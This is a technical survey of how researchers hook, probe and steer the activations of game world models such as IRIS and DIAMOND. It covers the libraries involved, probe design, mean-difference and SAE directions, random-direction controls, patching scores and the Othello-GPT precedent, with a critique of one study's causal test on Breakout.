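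TransformerLens now compares each bridge adapter's output with the Hugging Face model. Whenever Dumas's library loads a model, it checks that outputs have the expected shapes, attention probabilities sum to 1, an intervention changes the output, and skipping layers doesn't break the order of cause and effect. These checks caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the first day, though Dumas describes them as sanity checks, not proof of correctness.

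### Models written in JAX

JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, has no equivalent of PyTorch's module hooks. It compiles and differentiates pure functions, whose output depends only on their inputs, and a hook is state outside those inputs. Johnson (2024), in *Penzai + Treescope*, gives this as the reason hook-based tools are hard to combine with JAX.

Johnson's library, Penzai, edits a copy of the model instead. It represents the model as a tree of small layers, and a program inserts a new layer at a chosen place in the tree. The original stays unchanged, and nothing can remain attached by accident. Printing the edited copy also shows the inserted layer, which solves much of the record-keeping problem. But the model has to be built from Penzai's components. Johnson provides these for language models such as Gemma, Llama and Mistral, but a JAX world model would need to be rebuilt,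 with the risks that brings.

Many JAX models use Flax, a neural-network library with an older interface called Linen and a newer one called NNX. In Linen, `capture_intermediates` saves the outputs of layers without any change to the model's code, as Flax's *Extracting intermediate values* describes. To replace an output, a program can use `intercept_methods`, which puts a function around every method call in the model:

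```python
def interceptor(next_fun, args, kwargs, context):
    y = next_fun(*args, **kwargs)
    if context.module.name == "block_4" and context.method_name == "__call__":
        y = y.at[:, -1].add(v)
    return y

with nn.intercept_methods(interceptor):
    result = model.apply(variables, sequence)
```

This is the closest match to a forward hook. It has the same weakness as hooks under `torch.compile`. If JAX compiled the function before the interceptor was in place, JAX reuses the compiled version and the edit never happens.

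An NNX model is an ordinary Python object, so an outside program can replace a block with a small wrapper that calls the original block and adds $v$ to its output. NNX also has a `perturb` method that adds a stored value to an activation, but the model's own code has to call it, and Flax provides it for debugging gradients.

### An interface for world models

None of these libraries has built-in support for actions, game time steps or imagined futures. Challagundla and colleagues built WorldModelLens, published in June 2026, to add it. To connect a world model, a user writes an adapter that implements the four required parts from the first section as methods: `encode(obs, h_prev)`, which also returns the model's own prediction of the code; `transition(h, z, action)`; `initial_state(batch_size, device)`; and `sample_z(logits, temperature)`.

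IRIS fits this interface a little awkwardly because it samples a frame's tokens one by one, so the adapter has to hide that loop inside one of the methods.

Five further methods are optional: `decode`, `predict_reward`, `predict_continue`, `actor_forward` and `critic_forward`. The adapter has seven yes-or-no fields, set in advance. Five declare which of these methods exist, and an analysis skips whatever the model lacks. The other two record whether the model uses actions and whether it was trained by reinforcement learning. WorldModelLens fills in some fields automatically, marking any model with an actor as using actions and any model with a reward output as trained by reinforcement learning. The second rule is wrong for IRIS, whose world model learns to predict rewards from recorded play. Challagundla and colleagues list IRIS with outputs for decoding, reward and continuation, but no actor,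 so its adapter has to declare separately that it uses actions.

A program places a hook by naming a component and a time step. The hook can run before or after the component, at one step or over a range of steps, and short strings such as `t=5.z` can specify these choices. The hook function receives the activation, the current step, the component's name and the trajectory so far. The program therefore does not have to count positions to find a step in a cached rollout, as it would with a raw hook. It still has to count positions within a step, which in IRIS covers seventeen of them.

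Four operations use these hooks:

- `run_with_cache` runs the model on a recording and saves activations under their name and time step. For long rollouts it can move them to ordinary memory or to disk.
- `run_with_hooks` runs the model with temporary functions that replace chosen activations.
- `imagine` continues from a chosen state without further observations. It takes actions from the actor if the model has one, so with IRIS the calling program has to supply them.
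- Intervention replay runs a recorded episode again with one or more edits in place.

The cache can also store probability distributions, which WorldModelLens uses to measure surprise, the KL divergence between the code of the real frame and the model's prediction of it. In IRIS the encoder picks each token with certainty, so the formula reduces to

$$\text{surprise}_t = -\sum_{k=0}^{15} \log p(z_t^k \mid \text{everything earlier}),$$

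the negative log-probability of the tokens that really came next.

### Replaying a Breakout episode with one edit

Suppose someone has recorded twenty steps of real Breakout, numbered from zero, and wants to know what IRIS would have predicted if the ball had been further right at step 5. In outline, following the calls that Challagundla and colleagues use in their patching algorithm:

```python
_, clean = model.run_with_cache(episode)

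def move_ball(x, context):
    return x + v                 # all seventeen vectors of step 5

edited = model.run_with_hooks(episode, hooks={(name, 5): move_ball})
```

Here `name` is the adapter's name for the output of `blocks[4]`. The adapter may not have one, because in ordinary PyTorch models WorldModelLens hooks leaf modules (those that contain no other modules), and an IRIS block is not a leaf module. In that case, a raw hook on the block has the same effect.

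1. The first run has no edit. It saves the activations and gives the predictions for comparison.
2. In the second run, the model processes steps 0 to 4 exactly as before. IRIS's attention looks only backwards, so all predictions from positions 0 to 84 must be identical to the first run. If they aren't, the hook is running at the wrong step or something else has changed.
3. At step 5, which occupies positions 85 to 101, the hook adds $v$ to the residual stream.
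4. The predictions for frame 6 come from positions 101 to 116. Position 101 carries the edit itself, and the later positions can pick it up through attention. If the edit works, the model should assign more probability to tokens that show the ball further right, and the real frame 6 should become more surprising.

The recording supplies the real frame 6 regardless of what the model predicted, and the model predicts each token of that frame with the real preceding tokens as input. The replay therefore measures how the model's predictions change for each token. To produce a picture of the new game, the program has to stop supplying real frames after step 5 and let the model continue from its own predictions, as `imagine` does.

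The experimenter also has to decide whether to replay the recorded actions or have the policy choose new ones from the edited pictures. Replaying them ensures that any difference between the two runs comes from the world model, but the paddle will still move towards where the ball used to be. With new actions, the paddle can follow the ball, but the runs then also differ in what the player did.

### What WorldModelLens costs, and how far its tests go

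Challagundla and colleagues measured how much WorldModelLens slows I-JEPA. One step took 202.5 ms without it, 227.4 ms with inactive hook points, and 1,360.4 ms when saving every activation. Inactive hook points therefore add about 12%, which they consider small enough to leave them in place during training, while a step with full caching takes 6.7 times as long. They have not yet reported the hardware, the number of steps or the variation between runs, so the 12% is only a rough guide. The slowdown may also be quite different for IRIS, which runs a much smaller network many times per frame.

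I-JEPA is also the only model on which they tested the library in depth. They asked whether the image patches that its predictor attends to most are the ones that matter most to its prediction. They measured importance with integrated gradients, which adds up each patch's effect as the input changes gradually from a neutral baseline to the real image. Across the predictor's four layers, the rankings by attention and by importance agreed weakly at best, and in three layers the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. For Breakout, this is a reason not to rely on attention patterns alone when choosing where to edit.

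However, the experiment tests little of what is new in WorldModelLens. I-JEPA predicts hidden parts of a single image, without actions or a sequence of time steps, and the analysis only read activations and gradients, so it did not test `imagine` or intervention replay. The claim that one analysis works on every kind of world model is based on the shared interface and the existing adapters, and comparisons across models are still in progress.

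Challagundla and colleagues describe the software as alpha, an early version that may still change. Its future is also uncertain. In *We're a team building World Model Lens, a library for interpretability*, a funding appeal on Manifund, the developers write that they are students who have used up their savings on the project.

The most serious limit for steering is that some adapters re-implement a model without loading its published weights. A ball direction found in the released IRIS's activations would not be valid in a copy with different weights, even with the same architecture. The documentation marks which adapters load released weights. Anyone using the IRIS adapter should check this first, then compare its log-probabilities with those from Micheli and colleagues' code on the same recorded sequence.

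## Finding the activations that carry a feature

The code so far adds a vector `v` to $x_5$ without showing how to choose `v`. To edit the ball-position feature, a researcher chooses a layer, one or more token positions, and a direction in the 256-dimensional activation space. The researcher makes all three choices using activations saved from ordinary play, usually along with the ball's true position in each frame.

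For Atari games, the true position can be read from the emulated console's memory, which is where Zhang got the labels. The memory holds a value even when no ball is in play, so those frames are best left out. A skilled Breakout agent keeps the paddle under the ball, so the two positions are correlated in its recordings, and a direction found for the ball will partly track the paddle too. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) used recordings of random actions instead, to cover a broad range of states. A random player soon loses the ball in Breakout, so a mixture of random and skilled play is probably better for that game.

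### A ridge-regression probe

The simplest probe computes $\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is an activation vector and $\hat{y}$ is its estimate of the ball's horizontal position $y$. Ridge regression chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w \cdot x_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

over $n$ labelled frames. The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, coordinates that vary together can receive huge weights of opposite sign that fit only noise. If $X$ holds one activation vector per row, and both $X$ and $y$ have mean zero, the solution is $w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$.

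The usual score, measured on held-out frames, is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average $\bar{y}$ scores 0. A probe that does worse than this scores below zero.

```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.linear_model import Ridge
from sklearn.model_selection import GroupKFold, cross_val_score

# X: one saved x_5 vector per frame; y: ball position; episode: episode number
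scores = cross_val_score(Ridge(alpha=1.0), X, y, scoring="r2",
                         groups=episode, cv=GroupKFold(5))
w = Ridge(alpha=1.0).fit(X, y).coef_
direction = w / np.linalg.norm(w)      # length 1
```

(The `alpha` in this code is the penalty $\lambda$, not the strength of an edit.)

A probe uses every labelled frame, works for continuous quantities, and gives a measure of how well it predicts the feature. But the direction that best predicts a feature may be a poor one to add to the activation when changing that feature. Suppose one coordinate of $x$ holds ball position plus score, and another holds the score alone. The best probe for ball position subtracts the second from the first, so $w = (1, -1)$. Adding $w$ to the activation raises the first coordinate as intended, but also lowers the coordinate that holds the score. The average of $(x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})$, which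 needs the same labels, avoids this as long as ball position and score are uncorrelated. It points along $(1, 0)$, the direction the activations move when the ball does.

A probe fitted to too few examples can learn a direction that points backwards. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, warns that this can happen with logistic regression (the equivalent for yes-or-no labels) when, as in that study, there are only 216 training videos for activations of 768 numbers. Alam therefore reduced the activations to their 64 main directions of variation before fitting, and reversed any probe that scored below chance on held-out videos.

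### One position or all of them

A researcher can average the vectors of a time step, join them end to end, or probe each position separately.

Alam averaged activations over all the tokens of a video and later added the resulting direction to every token. This method suits a property of the whole clip, such as whether its events are physically possible, which Alam studied, but it suits ball position badly. IRIS forms $x_0$ by adding a position vector to each token's embedding, so the average over a frame is the average token embedding plus a constant. If the ball moves from the middle of one empty tile to the middle of the next, two tokens swap places and the average stays the same. Later layers may combine token and position in a way that averaging preserves, but this isn't guaranteed.

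Concatenating the sixteen frame vectors keeps all their information, but the probe then has 4,096 weights to fit and yields a different direction for each position. Separate probes need only 256 weights each, and each finds a direction for the position where a hook would add it. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector at cell 3 can't contain information about a ball that first appears in cell 10 of the same frame. The action position comes after all sixteen cells, so it is a sensible first candidate.

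Ridge probes take so little compute that a program can fit one for every combination of the eleven depths and seventeen positions, 187 in all. The highest of 187 scores is partly luck, so the location should be chosen on one set of held-out episodes and its reported score measured on another. The location where a probe is most accurate still may not be the best place to edit.

### The difference between two means

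Steering research on language models mostly uses a simpler method. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, give the standard formula. For activations $a_i$ from one set of examples and $b_j$ from a contrasting set,

$$v = \frac{1}{n_B} \sum_{j=1}^{n_B} b_j - \frac{1}{n_A} \sum_{i=1}^{n_A} a_i$$

For Breakout, set A could hold frames with the ball in the left third of the screen, and set B could hold frames with the ball in the right third. The method needs only a rough sorting and has no weights to fit. The vector $v$ also has a natural size, since adding it once moves the average "left" activation to the average "right" one.

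Anything else that differs between the sets also ends up in $v$, which is a problem when the paddle follows the ball, so the sets should have similar paddle positions, scores and remaining bricks. The method also fails when both sets have the same mean, as Abdullaev and colleagues point out. For example, if IRIS encodes horizontal position along a single straight line, comparing "ball in the centre" with "ball at either edge" could give a vector near zero, because the activations for the two edges average to roughly the activation for the centre.

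Matched pairs remove most of the unwanted differences. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses them with a recurrent network that models two colliding discs. The two members of each pair share the same history until the simulator changes one velocity component of one disc, so their activation difference $d_i$ comes mainly from that change. Liu and Chen collected 1,024 such differences and extracted a few main directions from them instead of a single average. For IRIS, the members of a pair could share nineteen frames and differ only in the twentieth, with the ball redrawn elsewhere in one of them. The redrawn ball would no longer fit its earlier path, so small displacements are safer.

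Pairs also show whether a single direction describes the feature well. When the differences $d_i$ point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports datasets whose individual differences had similar lengths but whose average differences had very different lengths. A quick check is to divide the length of the average difference by the average length of the individual differences. This ratio is 1 when all the differences point in the same direction and near 0 when they almost completely cancel.

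### Sparse-autoencoder features

Probes and mean differences require someone to name the feature first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. In the form that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use, it computes

$$z = \sigma(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = z W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets small values to zero. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of non-zero entries in $z$. Each activation thus becomes a sum of a few rows of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and each row is a candidate direction. Jørgensen and Hansen prefer these rows to the columns of $W_{\text{enc}}$ for the reason given above for probes: the encoder only has to detect a feature, whereas the decoder has to write it.

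SAEs need a lot of data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 500 million tokens of text, with 32 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. The same ratio would give IRIS 8,192 features. IRIS trained on only 1.7 million token positions of real play, although rollouts could supply more. The larger of the two datasets in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 68,538 driving scenes and takes up 3.8 terabytes.

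The features also come without names, so finding the one that tracks the ball still requires labels. Jørgensen and Hansen treat each feature as a ready-made probe and pick the one whose activity best matches a label. How features are selected affects how well SAEs steer. On AxBench, an earlier benchmark, SAEs steered language models worse than simple baselines did. With features chosen by label, Jørgensen and Hansen got close to the benchmark's fine-tuning result, though still below plain prompting.

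Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE's features are real. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic version of the test, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the directions. On real language models, SAEs with parts frozen at random values scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs trained on a network with random weights can get interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on a trained network.

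Tao and colleagues found the same gap in three driving world models. One SAE variant reconstructed activations less accurately than the standard type but matched labelled cars, roads and traffic lights better. Their own method groups directions into blocks and lets each block contribute to neighbouring tokens. On the larger dataset, its best single units located these objects with an average F1 score (which balances misses against false alarms) of 0.35, versus 0.24 for the standard SAE. Editing two blocks shortlisted in this way prevented simulated collisions in two selected scenes, but the edits were 10.3 and 2.5 times as large as the original activations.

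A probe or a mean difference is the better starting point for the Breakout ball, because the console's memory contains exact labels for it. An SAE makes more sense for features nobody has thought to label.

### Held-out episodes and control probes

Consecutive Breakout frames are nearly identical. If frames are split at random, almost every test frame has a close neighbour in the training set, and the probe can score well by memorising. Each episode should therefore go entirely into the training set or the test set. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained on 80% of complete episodes and tested on the rest. The `groups` argument in the code above also keeps each episode in one set.

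A probe with enough capacity can learn almost anything from activations that preserve the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) therefore also trains the same probe on random labels, and defines "selectivity" as the gap between real and control accuracy. (For edits, selectivity means how far the intended feature moved compared with everything else.) With sequences, the control labels have to stay smooth in time. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole label trajectories between sequences, so that each sequence gets a plausible path that belongs to another. Shuffling the labels of single frames would make the ball jump at random, and a probe could fail on that just because it is harder to fit.

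Probing an untrained network of the same shape shows how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the architecture. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information from random features. For IRIS, the most useful version of this baseline keeps the trained tokeniser and randomises only the transformer. Probing raw pixels shows how accurate a probe can be without a network. Breakout also needs a baseline that predicts the ball's position from the paddle's position alone.

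### What Zhang found in IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang's study, from March 2026, applies probes to IRIS and DIAMOND on Breakout and Pong, with 10,000 frames per game. For every layer and quantity, Zhang fitted a ridge probe with a penalty of 1 and an MLP, and scored both by five-fold cross-validation. These are the best-layer $R^2$ values for Breakout:

| Source of the activations | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
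|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 |
| IRIS, ridge | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 |
| IRIS, MLP | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.9987 |
| DIAMOND, ridge | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND, MLP | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.9994 |

The ridge probes did better in Pong, with 0.97 for the ball in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. Zhang suggests this is because the picture is simpler, without bricks.

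In DIAMOND, how well a linear probe can recover the position of the Breakout ball depends heavily on the layer. Ridge probes scored as low as −1.45 in the early layers and peaked at 0.81 in the bottleneck, the narrowest part of the network. In one later layer, a ridge probe scored −0.27 but an MLP probe scored 0.91, so that layer still encoded the position, but not linearly. An edit that adds a fixed vector would be most likely to work at the bottleneck.

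In IRIS, the choice of layer hardly affects the probe score for the ball's horizontal position, which rose from 0.84 at layer 0 to 0.85 at layer 5. The image tokeniser's output already scored 0.83, so the transformer added at most 0.02. That much could come from passing the tokeniser's information along, which the residual stream does by default. The paddle result is even weaker evidence about the model, because a probe on raw pixels reads the paddle almost perfectly.

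Zhang takes the flat profile to mean that the tokeniser handles space and the transformer handles time. This is plausible, but probing for position in a single frame can't test it. A better target would be the ball's velocity, which a single frame doesn't show. If a probe could read velocity from $x_5$ but not from the current frame's tokens, the transformer must have computed it or at least gathered it from earlier frames. The probe might not find velocity, since Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that inaccurate velocity estimates were a recurring failure in three other world models trained from pixels.

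An $R^2$ of 0.85 is also fairly imprecise. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere across the screen, this score corresponds to a typical error of about 7 pixels on a 64-pixel frame. Knowing only which of the token grid's four columns the ball is in would give a higher score, $1 - 1/16 = 0.94$.

The control scores in the table are also hard to interpret, so they don't show that IRIS extracts a ball position that is absent from its input. With 256 inputs and 8,000 independent training frames, a probe fitted to shuffled labels should score about $-256/8{,}000$, or −0.03. Zhang reports −0.51, so there were probably many more inputs, fewer frames, or test frames unlike the training frames. The raw-pixel probe scored −1.31 on the ball, even though the ball is visible in the pixels. It probably overfitted, since it had 12,288 inputs, more than the number of training frames. Oddly, the probe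 on the random model failed to recover even the paddle position. An untrained tokeniser could cause this by turning most frames into the same few tokens, but Zhang does not report whether the random model kept the trained tokeniser. Zhang also doesn't report whether the folds kept episodes together, how the probe combined a frame's token vectors, or how well the paddle position alone predicts the ball position.

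Zhang also tested which token positions matter by replacing each of the sixteen frame tokens in turn with zeros, an average or a random codebook entry. The three replacements ranked the tokens in nearly the same order. The top-left token, which covers the score and bricks, had by far the largest effect, and replacing it changed about half of the predictions. In Breakout, the effect of replacing a token correlated with its distance from the ball at about 0.56. Taken literally, this means that tokens further from the ball mattered more, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang's conclusion that tokens containing objects are the important ones. Zhang also found that individual attention heads concentrate on different parts of the screen.

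Even a perfect probe score does not show that the model predicts well from the information the probe decodes. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to the transitions of an otherwise exact simulator, probes on the current state still scored 1, but task performance fell. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four working versions of one world model. Their probe scores differ by less than 0.03, but their success rates on a pushing task range from 49% to 93%.

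### Zhang's causal test

To find out whether IRIS uses the directions, Zhang repeated the layer-5 edit at increasing strength $\alpha$ and measured the change in the predictions as a KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. If $p_i$ is the unedited probability of token value $i$ and $q_i$ the edited one, it is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{512} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. At $\alpha = 40$, it reached 0.033 for the paddle direction and 0.002 for the ball. For a choice between two equally likely tokens, 0.033 would mean a shift from 50% to about 63%, and 0.002 to about 53%. The correlation between strength and KL was about 0.97 for both directions, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

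But almost any direction would give such a correlation. KL is zero without an edit and can't go below zero, so it starts from a minimum, where its slope is zero. For small edits, its growth is therefore quadratic. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, write this as

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \alpha^2 \, \hat{w}^\top F \hat{w}$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to small changes in the activation. The value of $\hat{w}^\top F \hat{w}$ differs between directions, but the growth with $\alpha^2$ doesn't. If the strengths are closely and evenly spaced from zero upwards, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is $\sqrt{15}/4$, which is 0.97. Zhang's figure is what a perfect quadratic would give, whatever the direction means. At large strengths the approximation fails, but a bigger push will usually still disturb the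 predictions more.

KL also doesn't measure which way the ball moved. The formula contains $\alpha^2$, so small pushes to the left and to the right give the same value. A push that made a brick flicker without moving the ball could also give that value.

The sixteenfold difference between paddle and ball is just as hard to interpret. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle, but an edit of strength $\alpha$ changes the probe's reading by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$, and Zhang gives neither $\lVert w \rVert$ nor the typical size of the activations. A strength of 40 might correspond to a large displacement of the paddle and a tiny one of the ball. Zhang does call the single-direction push a coarse intervention.

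### Random directions and the decoded ball

Two measurements missing from Zhang's study would settle much of this. One is the effect of random directions of equal length. The other is the ball's position in the decoded frame, since KL can't supply it. (The probe that supplied the direction is no substitute, because adding $\hat{w}$ raises its reading automatically.) Together they make a simple test:

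1. Draw 256 numbers from a normal distribution and scale the resulting vector to the length of the ball edit.
2. Add it at the same layer and positions, on the same recorded sequences and with the same random seeds.
3. Decode the next frame, locate the ball by its pixels, and record how far it is from its place in the unedited frame.
4. Repeat with many random vectors and compare their shifts with those from the ball direction and from its exact opposite.

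If $k$ of $B$ random vectors move the ball at least as far in the intended direction as the real vector does, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors and subtracts their effects from the real vector's effect. Five are enough to estimate an average effect, but the p-value can't fall below 1/6. Reaching 0.01 requires at least 99 random vectors.

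Random directions can reproduce part of a feature direction's effect. Luo and colleagues tested a direction that makes a language model less inclined to agree with users' mistakes. Random directions had on average 26.5% of its effect, and none of the 320 matched it. They also drew 320 random directions from the eight main directions of variation in the activations, which is a harder comparison because a fully random vector mostly points where activations hardly vary. Again none matched the real direction, but the top 5% reached at least 91% of its effect. In a third set, they reversed the sign of randomly chosen pairs before averaging, and four of 320 directions did better than the original. All four had cosines above 0.8 with the original, so this kind of control can have a strong effect simply because it still contains much of the real direction.

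Luo and colleagues scaled every direction to produce the same KL on unrelated prompts, rather than to the same length, because equally long vectors can disturb a model by very different amounts. If the readout is the ball's decoded position, either scaling works. Equal length shows whether the ball direction moves the ball more per unit of length than other directions do, while equal KL shows whether it moves the ball more for the same overall disturbance. When the readout is KL, as in Zhang's test, only equal length makes sense.

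A test on decoded positions can still be too lenient. Liu and Chen checked the decoded trajectories of their two discs. For velocity edits, a random push of equal length failed in all three newly trained models, as it should. For position edits, the intended edit passed the basic trajectory test in all three models they tried, but so did the random push and no edit at all. Edits aimed at the wrong disc weren't clearly worse either. In Breakout, the corresponding wrong-object control is a push along the paddle direction, which should leave the ball where it was.

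## Editing a single prediction

Zhang edited IRIS by adding a fixed direction to its activations. Researchers can edit activations in other ways to answer slightly different questions. Once a hook is in place, switching between methods takes a line or two of code.

### Five edits

Suppose an activation has three numbers, $x = (4, 2, 1)$, and a probe has supplied the direction $\hat{d} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, of length 1, for the ball's horizontal position. The activation's reading along this direction is $\hat{d} \cdot x = 0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 2 = 4$. Four of the edits give these results:

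| Edit | Formula | New activation | New reading | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with $x^*$ from another run | $x' = x^*$ | (1, 3, 2) | 3 | Does this place carry what differs between the two runs? |
| Add with strength 2 | $x' = x + 2\hat{d}$ | (5.2, 3.6, 1) | 6 | Does more of the feature move the prediction the expected way? |
| Project out | $x' = x - (\hat{d} \cdot x)\,\hat{d}$ | (1.6, −1.2, 1) | 0 | Does the prediction depend on this direction? |
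| Set to 7 | $x' = x + (7 - \hat{d} \cdot x)\,\hat{d}$ | (5.8, 4.4, 1) | 7 | Does the prediction follow the feature to a chosen value? |

Replacement, also called activation patching, requires a second run but not a direction. It copies everything stored at the chosen location from the second run, so if the two runs also differ in their bricks, the patch may change the bricks as well as the ball.

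Vu and Nguyen (2025) note in *Angular Steering* that activations tend to grow with depth, so the strength of an addition has to be tuned for each layer. After the next normalisation, the edit's effect depends mainly on the angle between the activation and the direction $\hat{d}$. In the example, this angle is 29° before the edit, 20° after the addition and 90° after projecting out $\hat{d}$. Adding more of $\hat{d}$ brings the angle closer to zero but never past it, so beyond some point a larger strength changes little.

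Projecting out the probe direction requires no choice of strength, but it doesn't represent "no ball". If the probe computes $\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$, removing the component of $x$ along $w$ leaves $\hat{y} = b$, which is another ball position and may be off the screen. Setting the reading to its average over many frames is usually a better way to remove the information.

To set a probe's estimate to a target $t$ by moving along any direction $v$, a program computes

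$$x' = x + \frac{t - \hat{y}}{w \cdot v}\, v$$

Choosing $v = w$ gives the shortest edit that reaches the target. The target is in the probe's own units, so a researcher can ask for "pixel 30" instead of a strength of 40 that could mean anything. As a hook:

```python
def set_reading(module, inputs, output):
    edited = output.clone()
    x = edited[:, p]                      # p: the position the probe was trained on
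    gap = target - (x @ w + b)            # how far the estimate is from the target
    edited[:, p] = x + gap[:, None] * w / (w @ w)
    return edited
```

The fifth edit is for nonlinear probes, which have no single direction to add. It changes the activation by gradient descent until the probe reports the desired state $B'$:

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

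Here $p(x)$ is the probe's output, $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy between that output and $B'$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The weights of the model and the probe stay fixed. This edit tests whether the model's prediction changes when the probe's output does. If the probe is linear, every step is a weighted sum of the probe's directions, so the result is much like an addition. Gradient descent through a nonlinear probe may find a change that produces the desired probe output but doesn't correspond to anything the rest of the network uses.

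### The recovery score

To measure the effect of a patch, a researcher needs two runs that differ in the feature of interest. For Breakout, these could be two recordings that are identical except for the ball in frame 5. In the "clean" recording the ball is about to enter cell 9, and in the "corrupted" one it is somewhere else. The program repeats the corrupted run with one activation copied from the clean run, and computes

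$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Each term is the same readout from a different run. A suitable readout is the logit of the token that draws a ball in cell 9 minus the logit of the token that draws an empty background there. If this is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the score is $4.5 / 6 = 0.75$, which means the patch has restored three quarters of the difference. Scores for different places don't have to add up to 1, because the same information may pass through several of them.

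Some scores fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A patched readout of 8 scores 1.67 because the patch overshot the clean run, and a readout of −5 scores −0.5 because the patch pushed the prediction the wrong way. Clamping changes these scores to 1 and 0, so the overshoot looks like a perfect recovery and the harmful patch seems to have no effect. Clamping also distorts averages. Scores of −0.5 and 0.5 average to 0, but after clamping they average to 0.25, so noise can look like a small effect. Clamping can also hide a faulty pair of runs. If the clean and corrupted readouts are 0.1 and 0, a patched readout of 0.5 scores 5, which becomes 1 after clamping. It is better to exclude such pairs before patching and report the raw scores.

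Two of the scores in IRIS are known in advance. The model predicts the token for cell 9 of frame 6 from the vector at position 110, which holds cell 8. If the first nine tokens of frame 6 are the same in both runs, patching $x_0$ at position 110 must score 0, because the two embeddings are identical. Patching $x_{10}$ there must score 1, because the output head receives nothing else. The scores at the depths in between show where attention brings in the ball's location.

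### Othello-GPT

Most work of this kind builds on a study of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play. The model never received a board or the rules, yet its top choice of next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memory can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

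Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which were small two-layer networks, reduced the error rate to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained transformer.

To test whether the model used this board, they changed the state of one square with the gradient edit. They edited only the activation at the last move, from which the model predicts the next move. They edited one layer's output, ran the next layer, edited its output too, and continued through the final layer. Starting at layer 4, which meant editing five layers, worked best.

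For an edited board with $N$ legal moves, the error is the number of illegal moves among the model's top $N$ choices plus the number of legal moves missing from them. The edit reduced the average error from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 boards that can arise in a real game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 boards that legal play can't reach. Each wrong choice adds two to the error, because an illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so an average of 0.12 means that the model made a mistake on at most 6% of the first 1,000 boards.

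The unreachable boards are the harder test, because no sequence of moves leads to them and the model can't have learned the right answers from similar games. They also push the activations away from anything the model normally produces, which makes any edit harder to interpret.

### How later layers undo an edit

Li and colleagues edited several layers because they expected later layers to undo a single edit, as happened in one of their examples. They flipped the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, but at the next layer the probe decoded the old colour again. The new colour stayed only after they repeated the edit at later layers.

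The old colour came back because the edit changed only one position. The positions of earlier moves still held activations computed from the real game, and attention in the next layer copied information from them. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) describes the likely mechanism. Many attention heads copy each square's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square. This normally corrects mistakes. In one example, the model had the wrong colour for D3 at move 18, and attention at move 19 probably corrected it with information from move 16, when the disc had flipped. An edited disc looks like the same sort of mistake. Maar calls this account a rough approximation. In 82% of cases, a simplified version of it matched the colours that the real attention layers wrote.

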